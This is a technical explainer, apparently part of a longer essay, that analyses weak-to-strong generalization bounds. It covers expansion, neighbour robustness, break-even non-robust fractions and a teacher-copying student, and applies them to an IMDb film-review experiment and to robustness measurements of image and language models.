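In the four-text class, all the link weight at B1 leads to G1, and all of it at B2 leads to G2. A good text can be left out of V only if η is at least one half, so c from bad to good stays at 1 for any smaller η. The copyist disagrees with every neighbour of B1 and B2, so both are non-robust and ρ is 0.04. At q = 0 the limit on d is α, and the copyist's d of 0.04 just meets it. Since e = 0, the theorem's ceiling is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04, which equals the copyist's error rate.

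In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, a later paper that uses η-robustness, the simplified theorem in the main text combines an η-robust student with ordinary expansion instead of the stronger assumption. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) study inputs that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can learn. They argue that the student learns the hard pattern from these inputs and then corrects the teacher on inputs with only the hard pattern.

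Ordinary expansion is enough when η = 0, but not always when η is positive. Let G1 and G2 be the texts with both patterns, and B1 and B2 the texts with only the hard one. The copyist is 0.04-robust at G1 and G2, and ordinary expansion gives c = 1. The formula then puts the copyist's error on B1 and B2 below zero, although it is wrong on both. This example would not contradict the theorem if "η-robust classifier" meant robust at every input, but then the theorem's separate term for non-robust inputs would have no purpose. Replacing ordinary expansion with robust expansion removes the problem.

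### Why rare mistakes force a small tolerance

The set V in the definition can contain any inputs, but only those in the target set count towards its size. In the weak-to-strong bound, the target is the bad set, so V can include all of U's neighbours that are good, lack pseudolabels or belong to other classes without adding to that size. If links to the bad set make up no more than a share η of the link weight at U, V can omit all of U's neighbours in the bad set, and the robust neighbourhood size is zero. For c to be positive, links to the bad set must make up more than a share η of the link weight at every sufficiently large U.

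η-robustness limits a student's disagreement with all its neighbours taken together, so all the allowed disagreement can be with the bad ones, as it is for the copyist in the four-text class. We therefore can't ignore the other links and require V to keep a share 1 − η of the weight going to the bad set alone.

η must therefore be small when teacher errors are rare. If a good input's neighbours are distributed like the class as a whole, a share α of the link weight goes to the bad set, so η must be below α. Inputs without pseudolabels lower this limit further. The film-review rule labels about 6% of reviews and gets 11% of the labelled negative ones wrong. If a good review's paraphrases were spread at random over the negative reviews, and the rule labelled those at the same 6% rate, about 0.7% of the paraphrases would fall in the bad set, so a tolerance of 1% would be too large. Real paraphrases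 aren't spread at random, so the true figure may be higher or lower.

Lang and colleagues measured expansion on the film reviews only for η = 0. Their procedure for estimating c needs just one neighbour in the required set for each input, however improbable that neighbour is. To find a correctly labelled neighbour of a mislabelled review, they prompted GPT-4 to paraphrase a sentence and include the word that triggers the right pseudolabel, and they rejected attempts until one met the condition. This shows that the two are linked but doesn't measure the link's weight. The measured factor from good to bad, 0.85 for negative reviews, could therefore be much lower at any positive η.

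This problem affects Theorem C.3 less because its target is the good set, which is larger than the bad set. In a class where every input has a pseudolabel and neighbours are spread evenly, a share 1 − α of a bad input's link weight goes to good inputs. Allowing the bad input to disagree with a few per cent of its neighbours then reduces expansion only slightly.

### From average inconsistency to a non-robust fraction

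An engineer can estimate the average inconsistency γ by drawing random pseudolabelled inputs from one class, drawing a random neighbour of each, and measuring how often the student's answers differ. The neighbours need not come from that set. By Markov's inequality, ρ is at most γ/η, since the non-robust inputs contribute at least ρη to the average. Lang and colleagues substitute γ/η for ρ in their bounds to obtain guarantees for any student that "gives *most* points the same label as *most* of their neighbors". Such a student may disagree with some neighbours at every input, which the strict version rules out.

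Dividing by η is a problem because η is small. Theorem C.3 adds two percentage points to the ceiling for each point of ρ, so each point of γ can add 2/η points. At η = 0.05, that is 40 points.

Raising η reduces this penalty and makes it easier for inputs to count as robust. It also allows V to omit more links, so the robust neighbourhoods shrink and c falls. The theorem holds for each η separately, so an analyst who knows how c and ρ vary with η can compute the upper bound at several values and use the lowest. Even the lowest bound may not be below the teacher's error rate.

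### A fully connected class

As a simple example, suppose a large class has two possible labels, every input has a pseudolabel, and all inputs are neighbours of each other. Let α = e = 0.2.

The neighbours of any good input are 80% good and 20% bad. For any set U of good inputs, the smallest V contains the whole good set, which supplies 80% of the link weight, and just enough of the bad set, a share 1 − η/α, to bring the total to 1 − η. Since U can be as large as the whole good set, c is about 1 − η/α. It falls from 1 at η = 0 to 0 at η = 0.2, where a student that copies every pseudolabel would be robust on the entire good set.

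Suppose a student is wrong on 4% of all inputs, half of them in the bad set. It corrects the teacher's mistakes on 18% of all inputs and is wrong on good inputs that make up another 2%, so the disagreement is 0.2. The strict definition is useless for this student because every input it gets right has neighbours it gets wrong, and vice versa, so ρ is 1.

With η = 0.04, each input with a right answer is robust, since it disagrees with 4% of its neighbours, but each input with a wrong answer disagrees with 96% and is not robust. So ρ is 0.04, the same as the student's error rate, and c is 0.8.

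By Lang and colleagues' Theorem B.1, their weak-to-strong bound, the student's error rate is at most (e − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ)/(1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα). The theorem applies only if the share of inputs with a disagreement or a robustness failure is at most 1 − q − α. With q = 0 that limit is 80%, and this student's share is 22%. Here c′ is 0.833, so the bound is 0.08/0.667 = 0.12, or 12%. The teacher's error rate is 20%, and the student's actual error rate is 4%.

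| η | c | ρ | Ceiling from the true ρ | Markov's limit on ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 1 | none | above 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.120 | above 1 |
| 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.162 | above 1 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.202 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.240 | 0.77 |

The best tolerance η is the smallest one that counts the inputs with right answers as robust. Below 0.04, every input is non-robust and the theorem doesn't apply. Raising η above 0.04 doesn't help, because c falls while ρ stays the same, and the upper bound rises above the teacher's error rate of 0.2 just before η reaches 0.08.

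An engineer who knows only γ can't obtain any of these guarantees. The student gives two random inputs different answers when it is right on one and wrong on the other, so γ = 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0768, or about 7.7%. At η = 0.04, Markov's inequality gives an upper limit of 1.92 for ρ, which is uninformative because ρ can't exceed 1. Raising η enough to bring that limit below 1 reduces c so much that the bound could hold only if ρ were at most about 0.05.

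To see how small γ would have to be, set the ceiling equal to the teacher's 0.2. With α = e = 0.2, the bound beats the teacher only if ρ is below 0.7 − 0.4/c. Replacing ρ by γ/η and c by 1 − 5η gives the condition

γ < η(0.7 − 0.4/(1 − 5η)).

The right-hand side is largest at η ≈ 0.049, where it is about 0.0083. The Markov route therefore works only when γ is below about 0.8%, which on this graph means the student is wrong on at most about 0.4% of the inputs. For a student with an error rate of 0.4%, the route gives a ceiling of 19.6%, while the same theorem gives 1.3% with the true value of ρ and η = 0.004.

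Most of this loss arises because Markov's inequality must hold even if all the inconsistency belongs to inputs just above the threshold, whereas the non-robust inputs in this class are far above it, at 0.96. Each disagreement also contributes to γ twice, once from the wrong input and once from the right one, so half of the 7.7% comes from robust inputs.

Theorem C.3 gives a lower ceiling here, about 9.4% compared with 12% from Theorem B.1. This takes η = 0.04 and q = 0.036. At those values, c from bad to good is 1 − η/(1 − α) = 0.95, and the student meets the limit on d. The Markov route also improves, because η can now be as large as 0.4 without eliminating the expansion. It then requires γ below 2%, which is still far less than the student's 7.7%.

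Yet an analyst who knew that the class was fully connected could calculate the student's error rate exactly from γ, α and e, without using either theorem. On this graph, a student that is wrong on a share p of the inputs has γ = 2p(1 − p), so if γ is 0.0768, p is either 0.04 or 0.96. The elementary ceiling e + α = 0.4 rules out 0.96.

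## How fast does the guaranteed error reduction shrink as non-robust inputs increase?

In the weak-to-strong bound, the upper limit on the student's error rises linearly with the non-robust fraction ρ. The guaranteed error reduction is the teacher's error rate minus that limit, so it shrinks linearly. It falls from its value for a fully robust student (ρ = 0) to zero at the break-even fraction ρ*, with half of the reduction gone at ρ*/2.

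I derived the break-even formulas, the tables and the argument about copying below from theorems by Lang et al. and Wei et al., so any errors in the algebra are mine.

### The break-even fraction

For one true class, Theorem B.1 gives

student error ≤ (e − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ) / (1 − 2c′α), with c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

Here c measures expansion from the good set to the bad set. The theorem also requires that the share d of inputs at which the student disagrees with the pseudolabel, is non-robust, or both, be at most 1 − q − α.

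To find the break-even fraction, set the right-hand side equal to α and multiply out. This gives e + α − 2c′α(1 − ρ) = α − 2c′α², and solving for ρ gives

ρ* = 1 − α − e/(2c′α).

If a teacher is wrong on 20% of the class, a student disagrees with it on 20%, and c = 0.8, then c′ is 0.833 and ρ* is 20%. A fully robust student's error is at most 10%, half the teacher's error rate. Each additional percentage point of non-robust inputs raises this bound by half a point, which removes a twentieth of the original guaranteed reduction.

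Disagreement matters more than robustness in this formula. With α = 0.2 and c = 0.8, ρ* = 0.8 − 3e, so each extra percentage point of disagreement lowers the break-even fraction by three points. A student that disagrees on 25% of inputs can be non-robust on only 5%, and above 26.7% disagreement even a perfectly robust student has no guarantee. In general, a guarantee requires e to be below 2c′α(1 − α). When c = 1, this is the co-training condition, which requires disagreement below 0.42 for a teacher with α = 0.3.

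The case e = α is a natural benchmark, because a student that makes no mistakes disagrees with the teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong. Substituting e = α and writing out c′ gives

ρ* = 1 − 3α/2 − (1 − α)/(2c),

which is positive only if

c > (1 − α)/(2 − 3α).

This threshold is close to one half for a very accurate teacher and approaches 1 as the teacher's error rate approaches one half. When c is below 0.5, a student with e = α has no guarantee for any teacher, however robust the student is.

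| α (= e) | c must exceed | ρ* at c = 0.6 | ρ* at c = 0.8 | ρ* at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 13% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 10% | 29% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 3% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | none | 11% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | none | 2.5% | 10% |

The last column equals ½ − α. So even with the best possible expansion, a student with e = α loses its guaranteed error reduction before half its inputs are non-robust, and much sooner if the teacher is poor.

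The ten film reviews from earlier illustrate the threshold. In that example, α is 0.3, c is about 0.78, and the two students that copied the rule on a single review both had e = 0.2, so the formula gives a threshold of ρ* = 30%. The student that copied the rule on B3 has ρ = 20% and an error ceiling of 0.2, which is below the teacher's 0.3. The student that copied it on B1 has ρ = 40% and a ceiling of 0.4, which is above the teacher's error and so guarantees no improvement. Both students are actually wrong on one review in ten, and their guarantees differ only because B1 has three good neighbours and B3 has one.

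The guarantee also depends on which version of the theorem an analyst uses. Lang and colleagues give a simpler bound in their main text, Theorem 4.1, which equals 0.16 + 0.67ρ in the example with α = e = 0.2 and c = 0.8. Its break-even fraction is 6%, less than a third of what Theorem B.1 allows on the same data. Theorem B.1 may therefore still guarantee an error reduction when the simpler bound is vacuous.

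### What one more non-robust input costs

Theorem B.1 is easier to interpret after some rearranging:

student error ≤ e + α − k(1 − α − e − ρ), where k = 2cα/(1 − α − cα).

This bound is the elementary ceiling e + α minus a reduction that shrinks at rate k as non-robust inputs increase. In the running example (α = e = 0.2, c = 0.8), k is 0.5 and the bound is 0.4 − 0.5(0.6 − ρ).

The value 0.5 results from a short series of effects, each causing the next. Suppose another 1% of all inputs become non-robust, and all of them are good inputs that the student gets right.

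1. The good set is 80% of the class, so the share of it on which the student is both right and robust falls by 1.25 points.
2. Expansion guarantees corrections on 0.8 times that share of the bad set, so the guaranteed share of the bad set falls by one point. The bad set is a fifth of the class, which makes this 0.2 points of all inputs.
3. The student's total disagreement has not changed. The 0.2 points that no longer have to be corrections could be good labels that the student spoils.
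4. A spoiled good input is one the student gets wrong, so the right-and-robust share falls again. That removes another 0.04 points of guaranteed corrections, then 0.008, and so on, for a total of 0.25.

As in the self-training bound, each lost correction can add two errors, and twice 0.25 is 0.5.

The guaranteed error reduction shrinks more slowly when the teacher is accurate, because the bad set is small and each good input accounts for fewer corrections. At c = 0.8, k is about 0.09 when the teacher is wrong on 5% of the class and about 2.3 when it is wrong on 40%.

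### Where the ceiling becomes trivial

The reduction disappears when ρ = 1 − α − e. The ceiling is then e + α, the elementary ceiling that holds for any student on any data. This value of ρ doesn't depend on the expansion factor, though better-connected data lower the ceiling at every smaller ρ. In the running example, the break-even fraction is 20% and the reduction disappears at 60%. Between the two, the theorem still improves on the elementary ceiling, but not by enough to show that the student beats its teacher.

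This value comes from the worst case, a student that repeats all of the teacher's mistakes and disagrees only where the teacher is right. Its error is exactly e + α, so it is right on a share 1 − α − e of the inputs, and the teacher is also right on all of these. If the student were robust on any of them (taking q = 0), expansion would force it to correct some of the teacher's mistakes. Such a student can therefore exist only if it is non-robust on all of them, which requires ρ to be at least 1 − α − e. The theorem rules out this worst case, and so guarantees some corrections, only when ρ is below that value.

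If no input is both non-robust and a disagreement, then d = e + ρ, and with q = 0 the theorem's limit on d, its entry condition, becomes ρ ≤ 1 − α − e. The student meets this condition with equality at the trivial point and fails it for larger ρ.

If the two kinds of input overlap, d is smaller and the theorem still applies past that point, but its ceiling is then worse than e + α. A slightly sharper version removes this oddity. Corrections, spoiled good inputs and non-robust good inputs all lie within the share d, and the first kind has no overlap with the other two. The spoiled and non-robust good inputs therefore make up at most d − s of the class, so the good inputs on which the student is right and robust make up at least 1 − α − (d − s). By expansion, s is at least cα/(1 − α) times that share. Solving for s and putting the result into e + α − 2s gives

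student error ≤ e + α − k(1 − α − d).

Since d is never more than e + ρ, this ceiling is never higher than Theorem B.1's. The ceiling reaches e + α exactly at d = 1 − α, the limit of the entry condition with q = 0, whatever the overlap. A non-robust input raises the ceiling only if the student agrees with the pseudolabel there, because d already includes the inputs where they disagree. An engineer can compute d without true labels, so there is little reason to use ρ alone when the individual predictions are available.

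### Three theorems and the same teacher

Non-robust inputs affect the self-training results quite differently. In the table, α and e are still 0.2. The teacher is assumed to be equally accurate in every class, and non-robust inputs are assumed not to overlap with disagreements. The value of c is 0.8 in both directions, from good to bad for Theorem B.1 and from bad to good for Theorem C.2. For Theorem 4.3, κ is 5, the largest value that the cap of 1/α allows.

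| Non-robust share | Theorem B.1 | Theorem C.2 | Theorem 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2% | 11% | 5.8% | 15% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 14.5% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 15% | 29.1% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 58.2% | 60% |
| 60% | 40% | none | above 100% |
| Formula | 0.10 + 0.5ρ | 2.9ρ | 0.10 + 2.5μ |
| Break-even | 20% | 6.9% | 4% |

Applying Theorem C.2 requires choosing q. The theorem's entry condition is d ≤ α(1 + q(g − 1)), where g = c(1 − α)/α compares the amount of good neighbours with the amount of bad inputs. Here g is 3.2, so the condition is 0.2 + ρ ≤ 0.2(1 + 2.2q), and the smallest q that meets it is ρ/0.44. With this q, the ceiling 2(qα + ρ) + e − α equals about 2.9ρ. It passes the elementary ceiling of 40% at about ρ = 14% and is not useful beyond that point. Above ρ = 44%, no q up to 1 meets the entry condition, so the theorem gives no bound.

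The error bound in Theorem C.2 starts lower because the theorem makes a stronger assumption about the teacher's mistakes. With q = 0, any group of bad inputs has good neighbours with more than 3.2 times its weight. A fully robust student that kept some of the teacher's mistakes would have to be wrong on all those good neighbours, and its disagreement would exceed 20%. A fully robust student with e = 0.2 therefore can't keep any of them. Expansion from good to bad, which Theorem B.1 uses, allows some mistakes to survive. With c = 0.8, up to a fifth of the bad inputs may have no good neighbour, so a student can be right on the whole good set and still be wrong on those inputs. Theorem B.1 has to allow for a student that keeps 5 points of the teacher's mistakes and gets wrong 5 points of inputs that the teacher labelled correctly, for a total error of 10%.

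Theorem B.1 gives the lower ceiling once ρ is above about 4%. In Theorem C.2, each non-robust input can add two errors, and the larger q adds the remaining 0.9. In Theorem B.1, a non-robust input only weakens the evidence for corrections elsewhere, which raises the ceiling by half a point in this example. An analyst who believes both expansion assumptions can use the lower ceiling.

Lang and colleagues compare the penalty coefficient in their simplified bound, 2α/(1 − 2α), with a coefficient of 2, and conclude that theirs is smaller when α is below one third. This comparison leaves out how raising q increases the upper bound in Theorem C.2. If c is the same in both directions and that theorem's entry condition binds, each unit of ρ adds 2g/(g − 1) to the bound, rather than 2. That is more than k for every teacher with an error rate below one half, so on this measure the advantage of Theorem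 B.1 is larger than they claim.

For Theorem 4.3, setting 2α/(κ − 1) + 2κμ/(κ − 1) below α gives the general limit

μ < α(κ − 3)/(2κ).

Because κ cannot exceed one divided by the teacher's error rate in its worst class, the right-hand side is at most α(1 − 3α)/2. This bound peaks at 1/24, when α = 1/6, so Theorem 4.3 cannot guarantee an improvement for any combination of teacher and data once μ is above about 4.2%. The teacher in the table is close to this best case. The limit on μ falls to 1.5% with α = 0.3 and to 2.1% with α = 0.05.

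The last column measures something different from the other two, because μ describes the true labelling and ρ describes the trained student. A negative film review whose light rewordings all remain negative adds nothing to μ, even if the student changes its answer on half of them. A break-even of 4% for μ may therefore be easy to satisfy, provided that the student minimises the special training loss. For a student trained in any other way, Lemma 4.2 gives the same line, 0.10 + 2.5ρ, as long as e = α, but ρ is the student's own non-robust fraction, so a 4% limit is much harder to meet.

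All the columns hold the expansion c fixed while ρ changes, which an analyst can't do in practice. Narrower neighbourhoods or a larger neighbour tolerance η would lower ρ, but they would also lower c. In the example, lowering c from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the break-even fraction of Theorem B.1 from 20% to about 13%. The table shows how much the guaranteed error reduction shrinks as non-robust inputs increase under a given definition of neighbours, but it can't be used to choose that definition.

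### The student that copies its teacher

The last of the five students in the ten-review example copied every pseudolabel. Any student that does this has e = 0 and is exactly as accurate as its teacher.

Expansion does not forbid such a student, but it does force it to be inconsistent. Let U be the good inputs at which the copier is robust, and suppose that U makes up more than a share q of the good set. By expansion, U has neighbours in the bad set that get the same answers as members of U. Those answers would be right, and the copier has no right answers in the bad set. So U is at most a share q of the good set, and

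ρ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − q).

With α = 0.2 and q = 0, the copier is non-robust on at least 80% of the inputs. Substituting e = 0 and ρ = 1 − α, the smallest ρ a copier could have, into Theorem B.1 gives a ceiling of exactly α, the teacher's error rate, for any c.

A copier can have that smallest ρ. For example, a class with α = 0.2 can be divided into twenty equal groups, each with the same mix of good and bad texts. Each good text is linked only to the bad texts in its own group, and all the bad texts are linked to one another. The copier then gives each good text a different label from all its neighbours. A bad text's good neighbours make up 4% of the class and its bad neighbours make up 20%, so the copier disagrees with one sixth of its link weight. At η = 1/6 the copier is robust only on the bad texts, and ρ is 0.8. Robust expansion from good to bad still holds, with q = 0 and c just under 5/6.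 The copier just meets the entry condition, which allows d up to 0.8, and the ceiling is 0.2. No valid theorem could give a lower ceiling from the same α, e, c, q, η and ρ.

In most other cases the entry condition excludes the copier. If q is positive, the copier's smallest ρ exceeds the limit 1 − q − α by αq. Under the strict definition of robustness, every bad input with a good neighbour is also non-robust, so the copier's ρ again exceeds the limit.

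The theorem needs some penalty for non-robust inputs, because without one it would be false for students that copy the teacher. An entry condition could replace an explicit penalty, but a bound that did not depend on ρ would have to cover the least robust student admitted, and every other student would get that same bound. If the condition admitted every student, the bound would have to cover a student with error e + α, which keeps all the teacher's mistakes and also gets wrong some labels that the teacher got right. Cai and colleagues make a version of this trade by capping inconsistency, and their bound rises with the cap.

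The same argument explains why the penalty in Theorem C.2 is steeper. That theorem assumes expansion from bad to good. A copier is wrong on every bad input, so under this assumption it can be robust on at most a share q of the bad set. It therefore needs only ρ ≥ α(1 − q), which is 20% in the example with q = 0, compared with 80% for expansion from good to bad. Because the copier needs far fewer non-robust inputs, the ceiling has to reach the teacher's error rate much earlier. At e = 0 and ρ = α(1 − q), the ceiling 2(qα + ρ) + e − α again equals α. If a class expands in both directions with q = 0, the copier is not robust anywhere, as was the case for the ten film reviews.

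A student must differ from its teacher to improve on it even in theories that don't use neighbours. For example, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the expected gap in risk between student and teacher to their expected misfit, which measures how far apart their predictions are.

Theorists have also found reasons why training might not produce a student that copies its teacher. In one setting of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student and teacher are linear regressions with the same capacity, and the student trains to convergence on a finite number of teacher-labelled inputs. These inputs confine the student's solution to a subspace with as many dimensions as there are inputs, so it cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. Lang and colleagues point to earlier experiments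 in which students failed to match their teachers despite having enough capacity, possibly because of difficulties in optimisation. They describe expansion and robustness as an attempt to capture whatever structure prevents exact copying. The theorem does not depend on which explanation is correct, but it does require the student to be consistent.

A student may also move towards copying its teacher during training. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a small nonlinear network that learns from a linear one. They find that when data are abundant, the student corrects labels early in training, but overtraining can then make it worse. If this kind of decline is a drift towards copying, the bound shows when it would weaken the guarantee. In the running example, a one-point fall in disagreement with the teacher offsets a three-point rise in non-robust inputs. Going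 from a perfect student to an exact copier removes 20 points of disagreement and adds at least 80 points of non-robust inputs, which is at least four points for each point of disagreement removed. The ceiling on the student's error would therefore rise, even though falling disagreement looks like progress on a training curve.

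## Are real students robust on enough inputs for the guarantee to mean anything?

The film reviews used as an example so far come from the best test of these bounds on real data. In that test, Lang and colleagues measured every quantity in the weak-to-strong bound except the non-robust fraction ρ. They computed the bound without the term that contains ρ, which amounts to assuming that the student is robust everywhere. Whether the student they trained has a guarantee depends on the true value of ρ. The best available check is to work out how large ρ could be before the guarantee disappears, and compare that limit with measurements of other models.

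### The film-review experiment

The reviews come from a public IMDb collection, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. Lang and colleagues trained the SentenceBERT student five times on the labels from the "incredible" and "horrible" rule. In each run, they trained on a random 80% of the labelled training reviews and used the other 20%, also with the rule's labels, to decide when to stop. Many studies use true labels for this decision, which Lang and colleagues say greatly improves accuracy, so their test is stricter than most.

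| True class | α | c | e | Computed bound | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (label 0) | 0.11 | 0.848 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive (label 1) | 0.33 | 0.497 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The values of e and the student error are the highest of the five runs. For negative reviews, the bound is below the teacher's error rate, and the student improved on the teacher. The bound is above the teacher's error rate for positive reviews, where the student's worst run was slightly less accurate than the teacher. Lang and colleagues conclude that the theory can distinguish the two cases. Two classes make a small test, but the bounds are also very close to the actual errors.

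The way they estimated c explains much of this closeness. They defined a review's neighbours as the texts that a paraphrase model could produce from it. For each mislabelled review they generated one correctly labelled neighbour and checked whether a trained student got that neighbour right. Their estimate of c is this success rate divided by the student's success rate on good reviews in general. (The theorem counts only neighbours at which the student is also robust, but they don't appear to have tested for that.)

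The other reported figures give estimates of these rates. For negative reviews, the earlier formula for the student error, e + α − 2s, gives a corrected share s of about 0.095. This implies that the student was right on about 97% of the good reviews, 82% of the generated neighbours and 86% of the mislabelled reviews. For positive reviews, the same rates are 77%, 38% and 41%. These rates are approximate because the highest e and the highest error may come from different runs.

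In both classes, the student did about as well on the mislabelled reviews as on their paraphrases. When ρ is zero, the theorem gives a bound on the success rate on the mislabelled reviews based on the rate on the paraphrases, so the bound was certain to be close to the actual rate. The similar rates are still some evidence of consistency, because a student that relied on the trigger word would have failed on the mislabelled reviews, which contain the misleading word, and succeeded on the paraphrases, which contain the right one.

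However, a student can have similar accuracy on originals and paraphrases and still answer many of the pairs inconsistently. A student that is right on 82% of the paraphrases and 86% of the originals could give different answers on as many as 32% of the pairs, if its mistakes never coincide. The bound requires consistency on individual reviews, which the published averages can't establish.

### Putting the missing term back

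For the negative reviews, suppose that c stays at 0.848. Theorem B.1, the sharpest weak-to-strong bound, then becomes

student error ≤ 0.050 + 0.23ρ.

This reaches the teacher's error rate of 0.11 when ρ is about 26%. Equivalently, the student must be both right and robust on more than 64% of the negative reviews that the rule labelled correctly.

The other bounds have much lower limits.

| Bound, negative reviews | Ceiling at ρ = 0 | Added per point of ρ | Break-even ρ |
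|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem B.1 | 5.0% | 0.23 points | 26% |
| Theorem 4.1, the simplified version | 9.0% | 0.28 points | 7% |
| Lemma 4.2, with the largest possible κ | 4.0% | 2.2 points | 3.1% |
| Theorem C.2, the self-training form | 6.3% | 7.3 points | 0.6% |

Nobody has measured the class expansion factor κ for these reviews, so the row for Lemma 4.2 uses the highest value that a teacher error rate of 0.11 permits, about 9.1. Any lower κ would reduce the break-even fraction. Theorem C.2 does so badly because the measured expansion from bad to good is only 0.17. Even a fully robust student would need a minimum set size q of about 0.24 to meet the theorem's entry condition, and each non-robust review raises the required q.

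The table assumes that the student never disagrees with the rule on a non-robust review. If the reviews where they disagree and the non-robust reviews overlapped as much as possible, the break-even fraction would rise to about 38% for the sharper version of Theorem B.1 and to 2.3% for Theorem C.2.

The bound of Cai and colleagues covers all classes at once, and the positive reviews weaken it because the rule is wrong on 33% of them. Its margin m is therefore at most 0.34, and the coefficient of the inconsistency cap is at least 35. The rule is wrong on about 18% of all labelled reviews, so the cap would have to be below roughly 0.5% for the bound to fall below that error rate. The engineer would also have to choose the student by that criterion, which Lang and colleagues did not do.

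For positive reviews, Theorem B.1 does not guarantee that the student improves on the teacher, even if the student is perfectly robust. Its error bound is 0.37 + 0.65ρ, while the teacher's error is 0.33. A guarantee would need either c above 0.56 or disagreement below 26%.

### How firm is the 26%?

With the reported α and e, the break-even fraction is 0.83 − 0.485/c, which falls from 26% at c = 0.848 to 14% at c = 0.7. Below c = 0.58 there is no guarantee.

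The figure of 0.848 may be too high for several reasons. The theorem requires the lowest ratio across every student the model class could produce, but Lang and colleagues searched only the five they had trained. Checking every possible set exactly is computationally intractable. They used a classifier trained on true labels to check that paraphrases of negative reviews were still negative, but that classifier is wrong on 10.6% of test reviews. They also repeated the measurements while developing successive versions of their bounds, so the agreement between theory and experiment is not an entirely independent test.

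The sample is also small. The 25,000 test reviews contain only about a hundred negative reviews that the rule mislabels. If c is estimated from that many reviews, its standard error is about 0.04, before counting any error added by the search for the worst student. Lang and colleagues prove a theorem that limits how far the measured expansion can exceed the true value, but it needs far more data. Its error term is at least 16 times the square root of the ratio of the model class's complexity to the number of mislabelled reviews. For a linear classifier on 768-dimensional embeddings, the complexity can be as high as 769. With a hundred reviews, this makes the error term more than 40, while c is at most about 1.

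The rule's reported accuracy of 89.5% implies an unrounded α of 0.105. Using this value instead of 0.11 also lowers the break-even fraction from 26% to 23%.

The reported errors are also slightly inconsistent. The student's average accuracy on labelled negative reviews was 95.5%, an average error of 4.5%, yet the highest error of the five runs is reported as 4%. The two figures may come from different data. If the average and its spread of 1.4 points are correct, at least one run had an error above 5%, slightly more than the computed bound. That could mean ρ was above zero or c was too high, but with about a thousand labelled negative reviews in the test set, it could just as well be chance.

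### A tolerance below one per cent

All these break-even fractions use the strict definition, η = 0. A positive neighbour tolerance would allow some changed answers, but Theorem B.1 would then require links to the bad set to make up more than a share η of the link weight at good reviews.

The rule labels about 8% of the negative reviews, since labelled negative reviews make up 4% of all reviews. The bad set is therefore only about 0.4% of all reviews and 0.9% of the negative ones, so η would have to be below 0.9% if paraphrases are evenly spread. The earlier estimate of 0.7% for this limit was too low because it assumed that the rule labels 6% of the negative reviews.

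Real paraphrases probably fall in the bad set even less often. A paraphrase would have to drop "horrible" from a negative review and add "incredible" while keeping the review negative. GPT-4 made such swaps when instructed to, but a paraphrase model without that instruction would presumably make them very rarely. The 0.848 was measured only at η = 0, so it doesn't show how much expansion would remain at a positive η.

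The small tolerance also makes it very hard to obtain a guarantee from the average inconsistency γ, because the Markov limit on ρ is γ/η. Even on the generous assumption that c stays at 0.848 up to η = 0.9%, keeping ρ below 26% would require γ below 0.23%. If c instead fell linearly to zero as η approached 0.9%, as it does in a fully connected class, the best choice would be η ≈ 0.15%, and γ would have to be below about 0.02%, which means the student could give different answers on no more than about one pair of neighbours in 5,000.

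The student's reported accuracies give a rough idea of how demanding this is. It was right on 95.5% of the labelled negative reviews and 85.8% of the unlabelled ones. If neighbours were random negative reviews, the student would give a labelled review and its neighbour different answers about 17% of the time. The true γ is surely lower, because paraphrases are much more alike than random reviews, but it would have to be less than one-seventieth of that 17% to meet even the generous limit.

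### Image classifiers under small alterations

Researchers who test image classifiers often report two accuracies, one on ordinary images and one on the same images after each has been altered slightly in the most damaging way the test could find. *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2023) reports both for three networks whose training was meant to make them resist such alterations.

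| Image collection | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | ρ at η = 0 is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.0% | 30.0% | 31% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 52.8% | 18.9% | 34% |

The last column is the difference between the two accuracies. An image that the network classifies correctly at first but wrongly after an alteration is non-robust by definition. Images that it got wrong from the start may be non-robust too, so the column gives a minimum for the share of non-robust images.

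The worst-case accuracy is more useful than ρ here because it is the share of images on which the network is both right and robust. The weak-to-strong argument depends on this share on the good set. If a student's disagreement equals the teacher's error rate, Theorem B.1 guarantees an improvement only when the share exceeds 1/(2c), which is never less than one half. If the share on the good set equaled the overall share, the theorem would guarantee an improvement for the CIFAR-10 network only with c above 0.94, and for the other two networks it would not guarantee one at any c.

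The share of robust images could be higher on the good set than overall, since a teacher tends to be right on easier images. But these tests use very small alterations, and a bound needs neighbourhoods wide enough to connect mislabelled images to correctly labelled ones. Widening a neighbourhood can only reduce the number of robust images. The three networks also date from 2023 or earlier and were not weak-to-strong students. More recent networks may well do better, but an ordinary student with no robustness training would probably do worse than these three.

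### Language models under paraphrase

The film-review student reads text, so paraphrase tests are a closer comparison. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on the same questions in several wordings. The questions came from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that were too similar to the original or seemed to change its meaning. The models ran without random sampling, so any change of answer came from the wording. For factual questions, the researchers counted an answer as changed only if its grade moved between correct, incorrect and not attempted, so two different wrong answers counted as the same.

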